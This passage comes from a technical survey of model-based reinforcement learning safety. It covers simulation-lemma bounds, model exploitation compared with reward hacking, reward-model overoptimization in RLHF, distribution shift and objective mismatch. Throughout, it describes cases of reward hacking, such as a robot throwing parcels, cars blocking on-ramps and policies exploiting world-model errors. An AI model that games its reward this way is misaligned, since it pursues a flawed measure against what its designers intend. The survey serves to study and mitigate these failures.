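where L is the most that one step of the dynamics can stretch a difference in its inputs, and K is the equivalent figure for how sharply the policy's action responds to the state. For a wheeled base with L = 1 and γ = 0.99, K has to stay below about 0.01, which excludes nearly any policy that steers. Steering back towards the path usually shrinks prediction errors, but this condition counts every reaction as a way of making them grow. The bound also needs a cost that changes gradually, and the cost of the painted strip jumps from 0 to 1 at its edge.

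The bounds are also pessimistic when the robot can recover from a slip. The two-state example reaches 49.7 only because the robot never leaves the strip. If it drove out again after five steps, the same 1% error would hide a cost of about 4.6. In the exact form, the hidden cost is smaller because V barely changes when the robot slips. If a designer knows that the remaining cost differs by at most R between any two states, the bound shrinks to γδR/(1 − γ), or 4.95 for R = 5. In this example, a reliable way out of the strip lowers the bound as much as a roughly twentyfold improvement in the model would, but the designer has to know that the way out works on the real dock.

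Without such knowledge, a strict margin may leave no permitted policy, or only overly cautious ones. According to As and colleagues, any penalty on cost shrinks the set of feasible policies, so the agent may avoid places that are safe and rewarding but uncertain in simulation. By contrast, in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*, Brantley, Dudík and colleagues (2020) subtract an uncertainty term from the estimated cost so that the agent tries what it doesn't know. Their proof, which also uses the simulation lemma, shows that the average constraint violation shrinks roughly as 1/√k over k episodes, though the total can still grow as √k. That growth may be acceptable when the constraint limits fuel use, but not when it is meant to keep a vehicle from driving off a ledge.

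*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes an alternative that does without δ. It assumes that a safe baseline policy is already running on the real system. A candidate policy trained in simulation replaces the baseline only if an upper limit on the candidate's true cost is within budget. The method computes this limit from the costs recorded while the baseline ran, weighting each by how much more likely the candidate was than the baseline to take the actions that led to it. The method also allows a smaller failure probability in each successive test, which caps the chance that any policy in an unlimited series of replacements is unsafe. A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but the candidates it produces need more real data to pass.

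The method instead needs a baseline that sometimes takes the actions the candidate would take. The weights multiply from step to step, so if the candidate is 20% more likely than the baseline to take each of 25 actions in a row, that stretch of the recording gets a weight of about 95. A few such runs can dominate the estimate, so the method needs more data. The guarantee also assumes a known upper limit on the weights. The method trims any weight above that limit, which makes the estimated cost too low. If the baseline never drives along the ledge, no amount of its recordings can show that a candidate that does is safe.

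## Model exploitation and reward hacking compared

A planner can choose well even if its model predicts the wrong total rewards, as long as the model ranks the policies correctly. A model error that changes the ranking can lead the planner to choose a worse policy, and so can a badly chosen reward.

The general pattern is often called Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, quote its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In reward hacking, the imperfect measure is the reward. A robot rewarded for each parcel it moves might throw the parcels across the dock to save time. In model exploitation, the reward can be correct, but the learned model of the dynamics is wrong. The robot might then choose a route along a ledge because its model underestimates the braking distance there.

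### Opposite rankings

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans a house for someone who values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward function that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone, a reward function that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because it scores some unequal results the same but never ranks a worse result above a better one.

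*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to dynamics. With the reward held fixed, two transition models are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′).

The definition doesn't depend on an optimizer or a minimum gap, so even a reversal of a thousandth of a point counts. Skalse and colleagues warn that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and the same caution applies to exploitable models.

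### Why almost every imperfect model qualifies

The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that such reversals are unavoidable whenever the set of policies contains an *open subset*, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The only exceptions are a model that gives every policy the same total and a model that ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality.

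The proof compares the effects of small changes to a policy. Suppose driving fast slightly more often adds 3 to the total reward, both in the model and in reality, while keeping back from the ledge slightly more often adds 2 in the model but only 1 in reality. Both changes help in the model and in reality, but reversing the first and making the second twice raises the reward by 1 in the model (−3 + 4) and lowers it by 1 in reality (−3 + 2).

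The model rules out every such trade only if it gets the relative sizes of all these effects exactly right at every policy in the open subset. The total reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and for such functions, agreement throughout a small region extends to all policies. The model would therefore rank all policies correctly, which is one of the two exceptions.

Restricting the search to good policies doesn't help, because the set of policies within a fixed distance of the best one also contains an open subset. The set of nearly deterministic policies does too.

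Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding theorem for rewards, and it applies to the two-room reward once the cleaning robot is allowed to act at random. That reward ranks cleaning the attic half the time above always cleaning the kitchen, even though always cleaning the kitchen is worth twice as much to the owner.

### Where rewards and dynamics differ

One can turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking by constructing a new reward. In model exploitation, the learned model ranks a worse policy above a better one. For each of these policies, one counts the visits to every state-action pair in the real environment, with later visits discounted. The new reward for each pair is the worse policy's count minus the better policy's. The worse policy has a higher return under this reward, so the new reward and the original one rank the two policies in opposite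 orders.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the construction uses the faulty model only to pick the two policies. The new reward may rank all the other policies quite differently from how the model ranks them.

A wrong reward can misrank policies in ways that no error in the dynamics model could. Suppose a robot should flash its lamp at every step, but the reward function mistakenly rewards it for sounding its horn instead. The wrong reward ranks a policy that always honks above one that always flashes. Under the correct reward, no error in the dynamics could produce that ranking, because each policy's total reward depends only on the robot's actions and not on where it goes.

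A finite list of policies contains no open subset, so the impossibility theorem no longer applies. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite list always allows a different reward that creates some ties but reverses no pair, without giving every policy the same value. The two-room reward is an example. In their proof, they gradually change the true reward towards one that reverses a pair, and stop when the first tie appears. The 2026 paper adds a minor condition that this proof needs.

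Dynamics models have no such general guarantee. The counterexample in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has two states and three policies. One policy earns 1 at every step, another earns 0 at every step, and the third earns 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The robot is equally likely to start in either state, so the third policy ranks strictly between the other two under every possible transition model. Since no model can change this ranking, none can create a tie without a reversal.

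That disproves the guarantee, but no model in this example can be exploited. The example doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite lists, and the paper leaves open what conditions would rule out exploitation. A designer would be happy with a model that ranks every plan correctly, and a model will do so if the true totals of any two plans differ by more than twice its largest error in a total.

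### The safe horizon

Since exact agreement is too much to ask, the paper also defines a relaxed version. Two models are *ε-exploitable* if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. The model's errors on the two policies must then add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. The tight simulation lemma rules this out when its bound is at most ε. Solving for the effective horizon at which the bound equals ε gives the *safe horizon*,

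H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2,

where δ is the largest one-step error in total variation distance and rewards lie between 0 and 1. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, so H = 22/2 = 11. The discount factor can then be at most about 0.909. The largest possible total is 11, so the designer is accepting reversals of up to about 9% of it.

A simpler sufficient condition is that the effective horizon stays below √(ε/δ), which is 10 in this example. Doubling the horizon therefore requires a model about four times as accurate. With the same tolerance, an effective horizon of 100 requires δ of about 0.0001.

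The formula is exact for the worst case, but particular models can have much smaller reversals. For the paper's two exploitable pairs of models, in a three-state problem with a discount factor of 0.9, the largest reversals are 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula's limits are 8.79 and 8.52.

### From rankings to budgets

All these theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that observes the full state. A robot that steers by camera satisfies neither assumption. For safety limits there is a further gap, because a CMDP compares cost with a fixed budget and the theorems only compare policies with one another. The corresponding failure is a reversal of feasibility:

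Ĉ(π) ≤ d < C(π).

An error about a single policy is enough to cause a constraint violation, even if the model ranks every policy correctly. For example, a model that underestimates every cost by 30% keeps the policies in the right order but can predict that a policy is within the budget when it is over. A model can also misrank two policies with true costs of 3 and 4 without causing a violation, if both costs are within the budget.

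Unlike misranking, dangerous reversals of feasibility can be avoided on large policy sets. A model that overestimates every cost may reject safe policies but never accepts an unsafe one, although by the theorem it still misranks some pair of policies.

The safe horizon also applies to budgets. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the cost predictor is exact, no policy's true cost within that horizon can exceed its predicted cost by more than ε, so keeping the predicted cost ε below the budget is enough to meet it. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, that margin is 1. However, at this discount, a step in the painted strip 50 steps from now adds less than 0.01 to the cost, so it barely affects whether the policy meets the budget.

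### How the true reward rises and falls

The theorems show that reversals exist, but not when an optimizer will run into one. The best measurements of that come from language models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Because human comparisons are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its choices.

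As optimization against a small reward model went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. One of their optimizers, best-of-n sampling, generates n responses and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. The gold score then followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the responses have moved from those of the original language model. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler, or KL, divergence.) The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

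Two kinds of error contribute to the curve. If a reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both have the same normal distribution, half of every apparent gain is real. The true score then rises less than the reward model's score, as in the optimizer's curse, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual decline mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. The same kind of error in a dynamics model seems to explain the simulated swimmer whose real performance fell while its predicted performance rose.

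These experiments used GPT-3-era models, but later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train no separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

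More data postpones the decline, though only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Moving further than about log M from the original policy risks overoptimization without raising the achievable gain. To double the useful K, a developer has to square the number of comparisons, say from a thousand to a million.

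In their experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √log M fitted the peak gains closely. Plain log M fitted about equally well for the smallest reward models, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The safe horizon also grows slowly with data, but faster than the peak gains do. If the one-step error shrinks as 1/√n with the number of visits n, as in Ma and colleagues' visit-count formula, doubling the horizon takes about 16 times as many visits.

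### Staying close to a base policy

If every reversal counts as a hack, nearly all rewards are hackable, so Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a narrower definition in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a *base policy*, such as typical human driving. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earns.

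In one traffic simulation, a few automated cars are meant to shorten everyone's commute, with average speed as the proxy. With human drivers, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. The optimized cars instead block the on-ramps, which keeps the highway flowing freely but leaves the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

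true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ].

Here r is the correlation, the gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over states and actions. Suppose r is 0.8 and the optimized policy spends 10% of its time beside the ledge, where the base policy spent 1%, but otherwise divides its time in the same proportions. Then χ² is about 0.82, and the proxy has to improve by more than 0.54 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any real gain. The bound can't guarantee a real gain of any size if the base policy never went near the ledge.

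They turned the bound into a penalty on differences in occupancy and compared it with the usual RLHF penalty, which limits changes in action probabilities. The table gives median true reward (higher is better), in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action penalty (KL) | Occupancy penalty (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
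| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

In the glucose task, giving a simulated patient slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The occupancy penalty detects this shift. In the pandemic task, the penalty prevented hacking but achieved little of the possible improvement. These results also use the best of several penalty weights, which a designer who can't measure the true reward would have trouble finding.

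### New transitions and new judgements

Model exploitation and reward hacking differ most in how they are repaired. If a model predicts that a robot will stop in 30 centimetres and it takes 60, the recording shows the correct distance without anyone having to judge the behaviour. If a robot earns high reward by throwing parcels, recordings of it only add more examples of high reward, so someone has to decide that throwing is bad.

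New judgements help reduce overoptimization. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, a gold model compared the latest policy's responses, and the researchers retrained the reward model with these comparisons. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. For most variants, the improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

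If a handwritten reward is mostly right, it may need only a few corrections. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask a person to compare the behaviour of the optimized policy and a reference policy, and use these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the reward. When the person disagrees with the reward, training favours lowering the score of the behaviour the person judged worse over raising the score of the better one. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

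A dynamics model can also learn from human judgements, which is useful when collecting the missing transitions would mean driving off the ledge. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' method, RENEW, shows an annotator two imagined transitions and asks which is more realistic. If the model gives probability 0.9 to passing through a wall and 0.1 to stopping at it, this implies that the annotator will choose the first 90% of the time. When the annotator chooses the second, training shifts probability towards stopping. The question must be about realism, because an annotator asked which path does the task better might well choose the shortcut through the wall.

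RENEW uses most of its questions on states where several networks disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models of small mazes on 500 transitions per network and then gave them 1,600 comparisons. In 10 × 10 mazes, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2% with RENEW, and to 93.2% when the starting states were chosen at random. On two continuous control tasks, random choice did better in the setting with more training updates, while RENEW did better or declined less in the setting with fewer.

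In these tests a program, not a person, labelled each pair by comparing it with the true next state, so it could detect errors that a person would miss. People easily spot a robot passing through a wall, but probably not a braking distance that is 30 centimetres too short. A model trained from scratch also needed around a million comparisons to match the accuracy it got from a thousand real transitions.

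Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement between networks, but they didn't optimize a policy in the repaired models. A planner might still find the remaining 2.8% of wrong transitions in the 10 × 10 mazes, particularly where all the networks make the same mistake and so don't disagree enough to trigger a query from RENEW.

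## Policies that visit states the model was not trained on

Improving a policy changes the states it reaches, so a model that was accurate about the old policy's states can be wrong exactly where the new policy goes. This is *distribution shift*, and it is closed-loop when the controller's own improvement causes it. (A wet floor or a worn tyre also makes old data misleading, but by changing the dynamics and not the policy.)

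### A faster robot on the same dock

Suppose the operator recorded all the data at walking pace. The model's one-step error, in total variation distance, averages 1% at that pace and 20% at higher speeds. A policy optimized to save time spends 30% of its steps at the higher speeds, so its average error is

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%.

Validation on held-out recordings of slow driving would still give an error of 1%. At γ = 0.9, the averaged form of the simulation lemma allows a hidden cost of up to 0.9 when the error is 1%. When the error is 6.7%, it allows up to 6.0, which exceeds a budget of 5.

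None of this requires model exploitation. The robot speeds up because fast driving really does earn more reward, and it would do so even if the model's predictions at high speed were too high as often as too low. Larger errors alone make an unsafe plan more likely to pass the budget check. The unsafe plan from the earlier example has a true cost of 30 and a budget of 25. Even if no optimizer selected it, it would pass 16% of the time when the prediction's standard deviation is 5, but only about once in 3.5 million tries when the standard deviation is 1.

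### Why more of the old data doesn't help

Janner and colleagues' *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) splits the gap between predicted and true reward into two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as the sample grows. The second comes from the updated policy visiting states missing from the training data, and collecting more of the same data, such as recordings of slow driving, does not reduce it. The policy's true reward is guaranteed to improve only if its predicted reward rises by more than the sum of the two parts.

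Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the mismatch as a ratio. For each state-action pair, they divide its share of the new policy's time by its share of the training data, and take the largest result. If 1% of the training data is fast driving and the new policy drives fast 30% of the time, the ratio is at least 30. The model's average error can grow by the same factor. A model with no error at walking pace and 20% error at high speed has an average error of 0.2% on the training data and 6% under the new policy.

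This ratio appears in their bound on the total cost of a policy optimized in a model that is fitted only once. Cost here means a single score to minimize, with no budget. They construct examples that reach the bound exactly. They also warn that model exploitation is more likely in states with little training data.

The best data for a model fitted only once often cover all states and actions evenly, which on the dock would include driving off the ledge many times. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) argue in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* that learning a model that is accurate everywhere is both unsafe and unnecessary. A self-driving car, for instance, needs to predict which actions lead to a crash, but not all the ways it could tumble during one.

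### Collecting data with the current policy

Ross and Bagnell's remedy extends Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), an algorithm for imitating experts, to learning a dynamics model. In each round, the designer computes the best policy for the current model. The robot then collects a batch of transitions, half from running that policy and half from an exploration source such as an expert's driving. The designer refits the model on all the data collected so far and starts the next round.

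Running the current policy adds training data from the states it visits, including those where the model is wrong. If half of a batch comes from the current policy and the average error over the whole batch is 1%, the average error on that half is at most 2%, whichever states the policy visited.

The exploration half keeps the model accurate about routes that the current policy doesn't take but a better one would. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng used expert data only in the first round. With 100 transitions per round, those data make up 2% of the total after 50 rounds. If the model is too simple to fit all the data, the fit with the lowest average error can be poor on the expert data. Ross and Bagnell prove that with an even split and enough rounds, either some policy in the sequence does nearly as well as any policy whose states the exploration data cover well, or no model of the chosen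 type fits the combined data.

They tested this on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables, which had to hover and to fly circles with its nose pointing at the centre. DAgger learned good policies with all three exploration sources they tried. A model fitted only to exploration data worked with only one of the three sources in each hovering test. Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then stopped improving.

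### The correction comes after the violation

If the robot brakes at speed for the first time beside the ledge, it collects the data that corrects its braking model while violating the safety constraint. Ibarz and colleagues describe the same order of events in practice, with engineers collecting more real data and retraining after a planner exploits an inaccurate model. In the hovering experiment, Ross and Bagnell cut short any training flight that strayed too far from the hover position because someone would have to recover the helicopter, which takes no effort in a simulator.

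Their guarantee depends on the model's error averaged over many rounds, so it doesn't limit the harm done during those rounds. The early rounds can go very badly, as they did in Ma and colleagues' gridworlds when there was no penalty for model error.

The robot can collect some of the missing data where mistakes are harmless. Braking tests at speed in the middle of the dock would correct the predicted stopping distance without any risk of a fall. But they would miss an error that occurs only near the ledge, for example because the floor slopes there.

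### Weighting the data towards the current policy

After many rounds, most of the stored data come from policies that the robot no longer uses. In *Live in the Moment*, Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2023) measured how this affects MBPO, the algorithm from *When to Trust Your Model*, in simulated running and hopping robots. The model was accurate on the combined data from all past policies, but less accurate on 1,000 fresh samples from the current policy. Training it to convergence on the stored data barely reduced its error on the fresh samples.

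The PDML method gives each earlier policy a weight inversely proportional to how much its actions differ from the current policy's. For example, three old policies with differences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would receive 57%, 29% and 14% of the weight assigned to old data. The current policy gets the largest weight.

PDML reduced the one-step error for the current policy on all three tasks where they compared it with MBPO's. In a multi-step test on the hopping robot, its rollouts also drifted less from the real path. Total reward rose too:

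| Task | MBPO, all data weighted equally | Best result when weight decays with age | PDML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Simply favouring recent data accounts for 30% to 60% of the gain. The networks were also small, with four layers of 200 units, and a larger model might have fitted both the old and new data.

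None of these tasks had a cost budget. In a task with one, PDML could give early recordings of violations less and less weight, which would have much the same effect as discarding old data. PDML also compares policies by their actions, because the states they visit are hard to estimate from few samples. But in the glucose simulation described earlier, small changes in action eventually led to very different states.

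### Refitting on physical robots

Current video models still have this problem. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* that a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits.

In *World-VLA-Loop*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) refit such a model for a robot arm. The arm's policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The world model predicts the next video frames and whether the task has succeeded. For each task, they fine-tune the world model on about 100 recordings of successes and near misses, train the policy inside it, run that policy on the real arm, and add those runs to the data for the next round. Both networks restart from the same saved versions in each round, so later policies don't improve simply because they trained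 longer. WoVR, developed at about the same time, uses a similar loop.

| Task | Successes in 30 runs before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 | 12 | 16 |

The first-round policy learned to move in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they trace it to the world model's poor predictions of such movements, which makes it a case of model exploitation. The new recordings corrected the error, and the next policy pushed the cube more precisely.

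The overall improvement is large, but the second round added only four successes per task, which could be chance with 30 runs. The design also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using the new policy to collect data and how much came from having more data. The table counts successes, so it doesn't show whether the arm became safer.

Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) count violations in *FOSP*. They first train a world model and a cautious policy on existing recordings. They then freeze that policy and train a new one alongside it on the real robot. Both policies propose actions, and the system favours the proposal with the better balance of estimated reward and cost. The system adds each completed run to the data and trains the world model and the new policy on the enlarged set.

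The physical test used a robot arm that had to touch a target without hitting obstacles. It was trained on 200 recordings, 50 of which included a collision, and then tested on three tasks with unfamiliar obstacles or targets. The table gives the share of runs with a collision, based on 20 runs per task at each stage.

| New task | Before fine-tuning | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
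| 2 | 50% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

Successful runs rose from 18 to 35 out of 60. Cao and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as safe, which is hard to reconcile with 25 collisions in 60 runs during it and 14 in 60 afterwards. Bumping into a block on a table is acceptable while the arm learns, but a 23% collision rate would be too high beside a ledge.

In simulation, half a million steps of fine-tuning cut FOSP's average cost on a pushing task from 18.1 to 0.1. SafeDreamer, fine-tuned for just as long without FOSP's additions, went from 17.8 to 0.12. New data therefore seem to explain most of the drop in cost, while FOSP's design led to higher reward (13.2 against 10.3). The new data made policies safer only when the optimizer took cost into account. DreamerV3, which ignores cost, still had average costs between 26 and 290 on the five tasks after the same amount of fine-tuning.

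### When refitting settles down

Repeated refitting can lead to the same violations over and over if each refit discards earlier data. Suppose two routes across the dock each have a true cost of 30, the limit is 25, and the model predicts a cost of 0 for any route without data. If the designer refits on the latest batch alone, the robot alternates between the two routes and breaks the limit in every round, because the model always predicts a cost of 0 for the route the robot didn't just take. If the designer keeps all the data, the robot still breaks the limit once on each route before rejecting both.

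Rajeswaran and colleagues analyse model-based reinforcement learning as a game in which the policy maximizes reward in the model and the model minimizes its error on the policy's data. They prove that at equilibrium, where neither can improve while the other stays fixed, the model accurately predicts the policy's performance. The policy is also near-optimal, up to an error term that grows when the best policy would visit states the current one does not.

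If the model underestimates the cost of a route through unvisited states, new data correct the error once the policy tries the route. An overestimate keeps the policy away from the route, so the error can go uncorrected and a robot can permanently keep taking a needlessly slow route instead.

Reaching equilibrium takes care because a large change in the policy takes it to states where the model is poor, and a large change in the model can mislead the policy. When Rajeswaran and colleagues updated both at once, learning was either slow or unstable. They recommend updating one quickly and the other slowly, for instance by refitting the model fully and then taking a small policy step. When there is a safety limit, small policy steps also limit how far the robot goes into unfamiliar states in one round. *How to Fine-tune the Model* (2023) limits changes to the model instead, since an excessive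 update can make it impossible to find a policy that meets the guarantee of improvement.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) reports that predictions outside robotics can oscillate for a related reason. Someone intervenes because a risk score is high, the intervention lowers the risk, and a new score fitted to those outcomes comes out low. A dynamics model is less prone to this mistake because it takes the action as an input.

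Even if an engineer keeps all the data, the newest policy isn't necessarily the best. Ross and Bagnell's main guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked at random from it. It extends to the last policy only if successive policies come to visit nearly the same states, which Ross and Bagnell don't guarantee. To check this, the engineer can compare each new policy's real cost with its predicted cost before adding data from its run to the training set. If the gap reopens after every policy update, the policy is still changing too quickly for the model to stay accurate on the states it visits.

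## Prediction accuracy and safe control

Running the current policy puts the right states into the training data, but ordinary training still counts every recorded transition equally. It adjusts the model to make the recorded next states as likely as possible:

maximize Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a).

The controller then uses the model for a different purpose, to choose actions that earn reward within a budget. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this difference *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A perfect model would serve both purposes, but the likelihood of an imperfect model doesn't show which of its errors would send the robot over the ledge.

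### A better average, a worse ledge

Suppose a model misplaces the robot's next position by 2 cm everywhere, and 0.1% of the recorded transitions lie beside the painted strip. A new version halves the error elsewhere to 1 cm but triples it beside the strip to 6 cm. Its average error is

0.999 × 1 cm + 0.001 × 6 cm = 1.005 cm,

about half what it was, so an engineer who compared averages would choose the new version. But when the new model predicts that the robot will stop 4 cm short of the strip, the robot may really end up 2 cm inside it.

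The error beside the strip would have to reach about 10 metres before the average error rose back to 2 cm. Squared error gives large misses more weight, but it also falls here, by 74%, and would exceed its original value only if the error beside the strip exceeded 55 cm. Reporting the error near the limit separately would reveal the problem, although a validation set of 10,000 transitions would contain only about ten from that region.

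### Likelihood and reward in 3,400 models

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then ran an MPC planner with each model for ten trials. They compared each model's average reward with its likelihood on three kinds of data: expert runs, runs collected during learning, and samples spread across the whole state space.

Models with higher likelihood on the expert runs tended to get more reward, though with a lot of scatter. Likelihood on samples from the whole state space showed no clear trend with reward. A likelihood score therefore gives some information about control, but mainly when it is computed on states that a good controller visits.

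In another experiment, an optimizer altered a trained cart-and-pole model to make it control badly. It changed only the network's last layer, about 1% of the parameters, searching for a lower reward with a large penalty for any drop in likelihood. The reward fell from 176, close to the maximum of about 180, to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. A high likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will control well. Because this was a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

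### Newer evidence from planners

More recent world models go wrong in the same way without an attack. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) trained models on 872 human-piloted episodes of LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft softly. In five of eight training runs, the planner's results eventually collapsed, while the validation loss typically kept improving. In a separate comparison of five runs, the run with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best landings.

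None of the 108 statistics computed from the models and recordings reliably predicted the collapse, and the researchers withdrew their earlier claim to have found one that did. They recommend testing the planner in the game itself.

The models also underestimated the penalty for crashing, which matters more for safety. A crash carries a reward of −100, but the models predicted only −7 to −10 for a recorded crash 25 steps ahead. If a safety constraint assigned a crash a cost of 100 and the model's whole estimate of that cost were equally low, the crash would fall within a limit of 25. The pilots had deliberately recorded crashes, so the data included examples, but a crash takes up only one step of an episode that averages about 207. The underestimate was about the same in healthy and collapsing runs, so it doesn't explain the collapse, and a model that lands well most of the time can still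 have it.

A model's accuracy is also a poor predictor of whether planning will help. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added the same planner to two agents whose models were about equally accurate. Across 12 simulated control tasks, planning improved one agent's score on 11 and lowered the other's on all 12. They attribute the lower scores mainly to overestimates of the long-term value of the actions the planner chose, and they reduced the harm by using the lowest of ten value estimates.

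Training a world model may help agents partly for reasons other than better prediction. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), language-model agents trained on deliberately mismatched observations predicted much worse but kept a substantial part of their improvement on tasks.

### Weighting the transitions that matter

Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 46 papers that propose remedies. The mildest keeps the likelihood and adds weights:

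maximize Σ w(s, a) log T̂(s′ | s, a).

A common choice for w is the ratio in Ross and Bagnell's bound, which divides the share of time the policy spends in a region by the share of the data from that region. If the policy spends 10% of its time beside the strip, where only 0.1% of the data lie, the transitions there get a weight of 100. PDML uses a rougher version of this ratio.

These weights measure how often the policy visits a place, not how dangerous the place is. In the example above, the new model's weighted average error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5 cm, still lower than the old model's 2 cm. The old model would have the lower weighted error only if the policy spent more than 20% of its time beside the strip.

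Lambert and colleagues instead gave more weight to transitions close to an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but the planner did worse if all the training points lay too close to the path, because small deviations took it into states the model had not been trained on. The method also requires a good path in advance. On the loading dock, if the expert kept well away from the ledge, data from beside it would get almost no weight.

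### Matching values instead of states

A *value-aware* loss ignores how far the predicted state is from the real one and compares what the two are worth:

( E[V(s′)] under T − E[V(s′)] under T̂ )²,

where V is the estimated total reward still to come. If V depends only on the distance to the drop-off point, misplacing the robot by 50 cm sideways adds nothing to the loss, while misplacing it by 5 cm along the route does. The original version, VAML, guards against the worst plausible V. Later ones use the agent's current estimate, and MuZero trains its model with a similar loss.

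*Value equivalence* extends the requirement from one value function to a set of policies and a set of value functions. A model is value-equivalent if it gives the same expected next value as the real environment for every policy and value function in these sets. As Wei and colleagues explain, enlarging the sets rules out more models until only the true dynamics remain, so the designer can choose how much of the world the model has to get right.

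These losses do best when the model is too small to represent everything. VAML outperformed likelihood training in a small problem with a low-resolution model, and value equivalence did so with a model of restricted form. VaGradM, a more stable variant, did better than likelihood training with shallow networks or with irrelevant variables in the state, but performed about as well when the network was large enough. PAML, which matches the direction in which the policy should change, learned more slowly than likelihood training on a linear system and ended with lower reward. It did better on that system only with irrelevant variables added, and it matched likelihood training on simulated robots.

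A model may make errors near a ledge because its training data contains too few examples from that area, rather than because it lacks capacity. In that case, changing the loss function may do little to correct the errors, since it cannot supply the missing examples.

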